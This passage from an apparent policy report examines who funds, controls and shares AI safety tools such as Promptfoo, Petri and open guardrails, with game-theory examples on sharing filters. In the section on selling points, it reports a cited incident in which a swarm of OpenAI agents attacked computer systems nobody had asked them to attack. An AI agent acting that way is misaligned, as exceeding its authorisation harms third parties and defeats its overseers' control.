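The running total is more likely, because Insight Partners, the company's lead investor in that round, gave a figure of more than 200,000 in between, and a monthly count would have had to rise to that level and then fall to 130,000. The monthly figure is the best guide to how many people a change in the tool would affect, since many of the 350,000 may have tried it once and left.

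The figures for large companies also mix two measures. In July 2025, more than 30 companies in the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, ran Promptfoo's paid platform. By March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo said that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, relied on Promptfoo. That count could include companies where only one team used the free program.

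### The end of OpenAI's own evaluation service

On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down its Evals product and recommended Promptfoo instead. Evals was a hosted service on OpenAI's platform, separate from the open-source framework of the same name that it released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers would no longer be able to change their existing evaluations from 31 October, and the service would shut down on 30 November.

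Customers of the hosted service had no right to keep it running and had six months to rebuild each evaluation in Promptfoo, including its prompts, test cases and scoring rules. OpenAI warned that some scores might differ between the two systems and advised customers to check any AI model they used as a judge before relying on it again. A bank that had tracked its assistant's quality for a year might therefore be unable to compare new scores with old ones. Anyone who had downloaded the 2023 framework could keep using it, though it might eventually stop working with newer software.

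The move to Promptfoo also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, because they keep their tests in a file on their own computers and can run them on other companies' models. A company that wanted to use Promptfoo to lock customers in would probably not have started this way. OpenAI also has more reason to maintain the free tool now that it has sent its own customers there.

### Whether rivals still use and improve Promptfoo

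OpenAI's rivals have used Promptfoo, but it is less clear how much they still do. In March 2026, The Next Web reported that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. A month later, the project page still described the tool as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". These statements come from the tool's owner and may date from before the sale.

There is even less evidence about contributions. The project had more than 248 contributors when OpenAI bought it, but that total doesn't show how many worked for rivals. The 512 later commits don't show this either, since OpenAI's own staff could have made nearly all of them. A count of contributors by employer, before and after the sale, would show whether the number from rivals changed.

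OpenAI's rivals have good reasons to keep using the tool. It can run evaluations on their own machines, so they don't have to give OpenAI their test prompts. They can also connect a new model with a short program in Python or JavaScript, without asking OpenAI to add it. A rival could therefore keep its connection working even if OpenAI dropped official support, which makes hold-up a fairly small danger.

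But one of Promptfoo's main uses is comparing models, including those of competitors to its owner, OpenAI. According to TinyFish, GPT-5 is the default judge in its red-teaming tests. A rival that kept this default would be sending its model's answers to OpenAI for GPT-5 to grade. Users can choose another judge, but many people never change a default.

Rivals now have less reason to contribute to Promptfoo. If a Google engineer improved its scoring code, OpenAI could put the improvement into Frontier without paying for it. The old Promptfoo company could also have used the work in its paid platform, but it did not sell a model that competed with Google's. So rivals may keep using Promptfoo while leaving most of its upkeep to OpenAI.

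### Other tools that changed hands

Similar companies have been acquired. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, 13 of which involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Those numbers are small, and SecurityWeek may not define an AI company the same way each year.

The Agent Security Index gives a better picture of safety tools. In November 2026, 28 of its 102 tools had been acquired or had a parent company. Eight of its 17 guardrails came from large technology and security companies such as NVIDIA, Amazon and Fortinet. The other nine came from smaller makers, and six of those now have a parent. For example, Check Point owns Lakera Guard, SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and F5 owns the former CalypsoAI. Most of the six are closed products, so their customers couldn't start a fork if a new owner discontinued them.

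Among the open tools, the results of a sale have varied:

| Tool | Buyer | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks later bought | Development slowed and then stopped, but a fork continues |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Still open, with regular changes at least until August 2026 |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey | Still active in November 2026, two months after the sale |

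Ben, whose company sells a competing tool, presents LLM Guard's decline as a familiar result of venture capital and acquisitions. The sale of Protect AI to Palo Alto Networks probably contributed. When the sale closed, Protect AI's home page listed three products, Guardian, Recon and Layer, but not LLM Guard. Palo Alto Networks also tends to integrate its acquisitions quickly. It added technology from another acquisition, Portkey, to its Prisma AIRS security product six weeks after completing that deal (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

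However, developers also abandon tools that were never sold. Vigil, another abandoned guardrail, has no parent company. A buyer can pay to maintain a tool when its founders can't afford to.

The difference between LLM Guard and Promptfoo may come from how useful the free version is to the buyer. OpenAI sends its customers to Promptfoo, while Palo Alto Networks already sells security products that do much of what LLM Guard did. Three cases are too few to establish this, but a bank assessing a tool that another company has just bought could reasonably ask whether that company needs the free version for its own business.

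### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

A company can also give control of a tool to others. The best evidence of the effects comes from PyTorch, a program that developers use to build and train AI models. Meta created PyTorch and controlled it until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The new foundation's board included NVIDIA, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AMD. PyTorch had long been free under a permissive licence, which did not change, so the transfer affected who controlled it but not who could use it.

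Yue and Nagle collected the changes that 4,138 people made to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified each person's employer from email addresses and public profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. Because a few companies had known of the plan since about April 2022, the researchers treated April to September of that year as a transition.

The table gives the share of each group that changed the code in an average month, calculated from the study's estimates.

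| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Participation by outside companies rose by about 35%. Yue and Nagle report 25.7% because they divided the increase by the later rate rather than the earlier one. The rise was statistically significant during the transition, compared with people who had no known company, but not afterward, because the data had become noisier.

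Chip makers account for the whole increase in participation. Their participation roughly doubled, although the draft gives the rise as 47.1%, while other companies became slightly less active. Hold-up theory predicts this pattern. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its own chips, and that work loses its value if PyTorch's owner drops support for them. Meta could once have made that decision alone. An app developer needs only PyTorch's ordinary features, which were never at much risk of being dropped.

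ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer of PyTorch and made AI chips much more attractive, which could also explain why chip makers contributed more to PyTorch. The researchers therefore looked at TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, which had no change of control. If ChatGPT were responsible, chip makers should have become more active there too, compared with other companies, but there was no measurable increase. However, PyTorch was already more popular, so chip makers may have been concentrating on the likely winner regardless of who controlled it. NVIDIA, which had worked on PyTorch for years, was the only chip maker in the data that did not increase its contributions.

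Meta's participation in PyTorch fell by about a fifth from its level during the transition, to roughly what it had been before the transition. Compared with people with no known company, Meta's change is not statistically significant when the data start in April 2020, but it is when they start a month later. The abstract of an earlier version (Nagle 2024) described a "significant decrease" from Meta, while the 2025 draft calls it small. Meta may have planned to spend less on PyTorch anyway, which would be a reason to give it away.

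Meta employees had made more than 70% of all the changes to PyTorch, so even a modest fall in their contributions could cancel out much of the growth in contributions from others. Yue and Nagle found only a very small net increase in lasting participation. A maker that does most of the work on its own safety tool, as NVIDIA appears to do on garak, could similarly gain new contributors from a transfer without much increase in the total work done.

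The study offers little evidence about direct rivals. Only Google and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, competed with Meta in any obvious way. Google's contributions were almost entirely for its own chips, and ByteDance made eight commits.

### Why companies donate AI software

PyTorch's small net gain raises the question of what companies expect from a donation. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation. He compared the technical proposals companies wrote before donating with the blog posts they published afterwards, and also used a questionnaire and interviews.

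Osborne found that sharing control helped companies pursue their goals of attracting outside contributors, lowering development costs and influencing industry standards. Other companies are more willing to work on a project that no competitor can redirect, and volunteers dislike working without pay for a single company. A company that donates a project can therefore give up formal control and still expect to benefit financially.

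Individual developers often proposed the donation and then persuaded their employers. Their reasons could include reputation or a belief in open source, so a donation doesn't always follow from a company's strategy. Much of the written evidence comes from documents meant to win over a foundation or the public, and companies are unlikely to admit in them that they want to save money on an unwanted project. The interviews and questionnaire offset this only as far as people answered frankly.

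A foundation also does not guarantee that control is widely shared. Osborne cites research on OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud programs, which found that about 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits. As late as July 2024, almost two years after PyTorch's transfer to a foundation, only current Meta employees could give final approval to changes. The board could settle disputes about strategy, but Meta still ran the system through which every change had to pass.

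### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that people would see the tool's results as "neutral and credible". It compared the move to its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. IT Brief New Zealand described the transfer as part of a wider debate about who should control the tools for judging AI models.

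Anthropic had a particular reason to want Petri transferred, since the tool's first ranking had put Anthropic's own model at the top. Anthropic also lost little exclusivity in the transfer, because Petri's code was already public. But it gave up the power to decide alone which scenarios and scoring methods would go into the official version.

Meridian's independence is harder to judge. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no terms for the transfer and did not explain who governs or funds Meridian. PyTorch's foundation, by contrast, named the companies on its board from the start. Meridian does have a major partner besides Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute. The two work together on Inspect, which idvorkin-ai-tools' *AI Safety Institutes* lists as a joint framework. The institute has its own interest in Petri, which it uses to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

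Anthropic has since said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that outside evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it for money or operations. The standard is for organisations such as METR that examine Anthropic directly, while Meridian maintains a tool that anyone can run. But the standard could help here too, because a tool's maintainer can also favour a company, for example by choosing scenarios that the company's models handle well. Meridian could publish its accounts to show whether it depends on such a company for money.

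Anthropic probably keeps considerable influence over Petri even after transferring it. Its researchers designed the tool, and the company announced the transfer together with a new version that connects Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic testing tool. Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it will notice faults early and have strong views on what to fix. Yue and Nagle point out that people can hold control through expertise and past work as well as formal rules. Python's creator directed the language for years on that basis before he had any official title.

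This influence is not necessarily bad, since Meridian has good reason to listen to the people who know Petri best. The transfer will have made a real difference if Meridian accepts changes that Anthropic opposes, or if rival laboratories start contributing their own scenarios. Users can check part of this in the public code.

Meridian also has to pay for the work. If Anthropic reduced its contributions, as Meta did during PyTorch's first year under the foundation, others would have to contribute more. Neutrality and well-known users don't guarantee an income. Inspect Evals had to appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund even though METR and the research institute RAND were among its users.

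## What shared tools do to competition over safety

When a company publishes a safety tool, its rivals' AI systems may become less likely to cause an accident. People disagree about whether this is good for the company. It will lose sales by helping its rivals catch up if customers choose an AI supplier partly for its safety. But every company gains from having safer rivals if an accident at one of them turns the public and lawmakers against the whole industry.

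### A selling point or a shared interest

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that safety helps a company compete only if customers want safer products, can tell which ones are safer, and buy accordingly. Accidents also have to hurt the company through lost reputation, lawsuits or fines. The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't judge a complex model for themselves, just as they can't judge the software in an aircraft, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the people depicted but mostly not the AI company.

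A company that wins customers through safety has good reason to keep its tools to itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on one provider's model. Each firm can train its chatbot further to make fewer costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm's profits rise when its own costs fall and drop when its competitors' costs fall. Competition therefore generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because part of each firm's gain comes at the others' expense. In this model, a travel agency that gave its competitors a better filter would reduce its own profits.

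Tsoy's model covers ordinary mistakes but not catastrophes, where the case for sharing is strongest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an accident caused by one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry. It compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and warns of a new "AI winter", an industry collapse that could last a generation.

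Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and urged every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them.

The two views are compatible because they apply to different accidents. If a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund rule, its customers may go to another agency. If an AI agent shut down a country's hospitals, its maker and the maker's rivals would probably face the same new laws and frightened customers. A self-interested developer should therefore be more willing to share a filter that blocks help with biological weapons than one that keeps a chatbot polite. But the weapons filter would also help attackers more if anyone could download it.

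### OpenAI's release and Anthropic's customers

The clearest claim that safety tools win customers concerns OpenAI's classifier gpt-oss-safeguard. Nolan reported in Fortune that some people thought OpenAI might be trying to reduce an advantage held by Anthropic, whose Claude models were gaining business customers partly because of a reputation for robust guardrails. Nolan did not name anyone who held this view, and OpenAI's representatives only pointed to the company's announcement and technical report.

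The article cites market shares from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In July 2025, Anthropic had 32% of businesses' use of large language models and OpenAI had 25%. In coding, the figures were 42% and 21%. These shares suggest that Claude's skill at programming mattered a great deal, though they don't show why customers chose it. If coding made up a third of all use, the two companies would have equal shares of everything else. If it made up half, OpenAI would lead outside coding by 29% to 22%. Guardrails should matter at least as much for a bank's chat assistant as for its programmers, so an advantage based on them should also appear outside coding.

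The release was also poorly suited to taking customers from Anthropic. A bank can use gpt-oss-safeguard with Claude as easily as with OpenAI's models, so the classifier removes one possible reason to choose Claude without adding a reason to choose OpenAI. Anthropic's own classifiers come with Claude, whereas the bank has to set up OpenAI's itself. Businesses could also already download WildGuard, which caught slightly more of the plainly harmful requests in tests by Waibl and colleagues. OpenAI may still have hoped that the release would win customers from Anthropic. To show that it did, someone would have to ask businesses why they changed suppliers, or find that Anthropic lost the customers who cared most about guardrails. Nolan's article offers no evidence of either kind.

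Anthropic's own evidence is mostly about recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many people joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that this "sometimes" happens with customers too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise its practices to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much those practices matter.

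Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy includes publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt. If this works, the industry becomes safer, but Anthropic loses each advantage as rivals copy it and has to find another. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which pushes others to do the same. Amodei partly agrees. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

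Investors may reward caution too, though the evidence is weak. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But investors may have been buying because of rumours that had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

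### An example with two developers

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer has a filter that would cut its only rival's chance of an accident from 10% a year to 4%. An accident at the rival would cost the developer 100 in lost sales and new regulation, while keeping the filter to itself is worth 5.

| What happens | Rival's chance of an accident | Expected cost to the developer | Saved by sharing | Net result of sharing |
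|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the filter | 10% | 10 | | |
| Developer shares it, rival's pace stays the same | 4% | 4 | 6 | **+1** |
| Developer shares it, rival deploys faster | 7% | 7 | 3 | **−2** |

Sharing the filter benefits the developer only if the rival's chance of an accident ends up below 5%. If the rival deploys faster and so undoes more than a sixth of the filter's benefit, the developer does better to keep the filter to itself. If the rival undoes half the benefit, as in the last row, sharing is better only when the developer's loss from an accident would exceed about 167.

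Even when sharing benefits the developer, it doesn't improve its position against its rival. In the second row, the developer gains 1. If an accident would also cost the rival 100, the rival gains 6, plus any customers the developer had been winning with the filter.

The last row becomes more troubling if each developer has a tool that the other lacks. Suppose an accident at either developer causes each of them a loss of 100, and each tool cuts the other developer's accident risk from 10% to 7%, after accounting for faster deployment. A developer then loses 2 by giving its tool away and gains 3 by receiving the other's. The table shows one developer's result.

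| | Other developer shares | Other developer keeps its tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shares** | +1 | −2 |
| **Developer keeps its tool** | +3 | 0 |

Each developer does better by keeping its tool private, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both shared. Askell and colleagues use the same kind of table to explain why companies in a race might all spend less on safety than they would like. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting the other side, and a large loss if nobody cooperates.

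Trust alone wouldn't help, because a developer certain to receive the other's tool would still gain 2 by keeping its own. The companies could instead agree to swap tools. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since each can retaliate if the other cheats. An open licence weakens this threat because a rival gets the published version whether or not it gives anything back. The developer can still withhold later versions, which would be a substantial penalty if the tool is a filter that goes out of date quickly.

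The developer's motive also affects how likely a release is to reduce risk. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory's public warnings about dangerous capabilities, not its release of tools. A warning helps defenders prepare, but rivals may take it as a sign that they are falling behind and speed up. In the model, if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall, because it would stay silent if a warning would increase the risk. A subsidy or another outside reward removes this guarantee.

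Suppose that after receiving the filter, the rival would deploy so much faster that its risk rose from 10% to 12%. A developer that cared only about accidents would not share the filter. But a developer that expected the release to bring in 10 from sales of another product would publish it, because it would still gain 3 after losing 5 from giving up exclusivity and 2 in expected accident costs. Commercial benefits make releases more common, but they also make a release weaker evidence that its maker expects it to reduce accidents.

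### Faster deployment as a side effect

The example depends heavily on how much faster rivals deploy once they have a better safety tool, and most of the evidence on this is indirect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that shared safety advances could make AI systems more capable or more suitable for deployment, but it does not measure this risk.

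The business case for free guardrails depends on a similar assumption, that companies will launch more chat assistants. This may be good for everyone, since customers get a useful service. But if a guardrail halves each assistant's chance of an accident and three times as many companies launch assistants, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

Similar effects have appeared in other fields. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1975 that laws requiring seat belts were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection. It also cites a 2004 study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the same concern about people who operate AI systems. The comparison is loose, because a driver decides how fast to go from moment to moment, while an AI company usually decides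 on a launch over weeks and has lawyers and managers who can object.

Game theory suggests that faster development could cancel out a shared tool's entire safety benefit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while sharing a risk of disaster. The model includes a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, which rises at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance past the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. If a shared tool raised the threshold further, a leader following this rule would advance further before pausing, so the industry would get more capable AI but no lasting reduction in danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh, studying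 a game of this kind, found that racing can continue forever when risk is low but not when it is high. A tool that makes AI safer could therefore also remove a reason to slow down.

People in an experiment behaved much like the firm that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs and could choose an unsafe option that was faster and paid more. They chose it often, even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The experiment didn't test how being given a safety tool would affect their choices.

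Sharing a safety filter probably affects some rivals differently from others. A cautious company that is holding back a model until its filter is good enough will launch sooner if another company gives it a better one. A careless company would have launched anyway, so if it installs the filter, most of the reduction in risk should last. But it is less likely to install one, because filters use computing time and turn away some honest customers.

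### When a filter decides the launch date

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This pause was separate from the six-week delay in training. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

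The pause shows that an inadequate filter can delay a product, so a better filter can bring the launch forward, at least at a company that is willing to wait. The earlier launch wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous, because if Anthropic's standard is high enough, a better filter could allow the company to release the model sooner with no more risk.

But the pause does show how valuable a filter has become. Suppose that in the two-developer example, the filter lets the developer launch weeks before the rival, and exclusive use is worth 20 instead of 5. The developer would then keep the filter to itself even if sharing it would eliminate the rival's risk, because eliminating that risk would save the developer only 10. If sharing only cut the risk from 10% to 4%, as in the original example, it would be worthwhile only if an accident at the rival would cost the developer more than about 333.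 More capable models could make accidents that costly, so the case for sharing may have become stronger too. However, the developer loses sales from a delayed launch immediately, whereas the accident may never happen.

The International AI Safety Report points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Anthropic runs this risk while it improves its classifiers. A rival with lower standards doesn't, and may be able to launch without better classifiers.

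Under this pressure, developers have kept sharing tools for testing models, such as Petri and Promptfoo. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) helps explain why such tools are easier to share than the results they produce. Competitors who saw results from an unreleased model could learn that a better product is coming, or that they are falling behind, and be tempted to rush. They would learn very little about Anthropic's next model from Petri's code.

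Developers share less of the filters that protect their own products, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. But according to Johnson, Anthropic gives staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This lets outsiders check Anthropic's safeguards independently without the company giving those safeguards to competitors.

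Developers may keep their filters secret to stop attackers practising on them, as well as to protect a competitive lead. A company worried only about attackers could still share its filter with other developers in confidence, while one protecting its lead would refuse. But a refusal wouldn't prove a competitive motive, because the company might be following legal advice. Askell and colleagues recommended joint research on safety problems provided that it complies with competition law, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

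### Who pays for shared tools

A shared tool can go unfunded even when it is worth far more than it costs. Suppose a filter costs 12 a year to maintain and saves each of five developers 4 a year. Together they save 20, but no developer saves enough to pay for the filter alone, and each would prefer that the other four split the cost.

Tsoy finds a milder version of this problem even when users pay. The company that supplies an AI model may spend too little on safety because its fees don't cover the full benefit to the firms that build on the model. The maker of an open tool collects no fee from most of its users, so it has even less reason to spend on their safety.

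Companies, governments and nonprofits have different reasons for paying anyway.

| Who pays | Example | Reason to pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | NVIDIA develops NeMo Guardrails | The tool helps sell another product or meets the company's own needs | Support may end when the business reason does |
| Governments | The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect | Public safety, with no commercial rivals to worry about | Funding depends on political priorities |
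| Nonprofits | ROOST tests and promotes open tools for online safety | The organisation's mission | The work depends on outside money or tools |

Technology companies can pool safety work through nonprofits such as ROOST. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST says it worked with OpenAI for months on gpt-oss-safeguard, and that OpenAI was the second major technology company to openly release important safety software through it. ROOST also started a Model Community for anyone who uses open AI models to protect online spaces, and planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face for December 2025. The announcement gives no figures for ROOST's budget or membership.

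OpenAI paid to train the model, which was the most expensive part. ROOST contributed testing, publicity and a place for users to compare notes. These are useful, especially for small organisations that need help writing policies, but they don't fund the next version of the model. ROOST called the release a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of the published weights, but somebody still has to pay to keep them up to date.

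ROOST also described gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's safety systems, but OpenAI kept its internal version private. Contributions to a shared pool will probably follow this pattern. Companies will contribute tools they have already built and don't mind their rivals using, but they are much less likely to contribute a filter that determines when they can launch their next model.

A government can pay for tools that no company wants to give away, but if the tools are open, it can't choose who benefits. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models cheaper computing power for AI developers and finds that it can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. In some circumstances, it is better to subsidise only the most safety-conscious developer. An open filter also reaches careless developers, but unlike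 cheaper computing power, it can't directly make their models more capable, so it is probably safer for a government to give everyone.

Insurance might be another source of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require frontier AI developers to carry insurance, preferably in a form that pools their risks, and that the insurer become the centre of the industry's self-regulation. An insurer that pays for accidents at any of its members would have a reason to fund a filter for all of them, because it would save money whichever member avoided an accident. In the example above, it would spend 12 and gain the full 20.

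The nuclear industry has a similar scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. A voluntary fund for AI safety tools could not impose such penalties, so the developers most in need of better filters could refuse to pay for them or use them.
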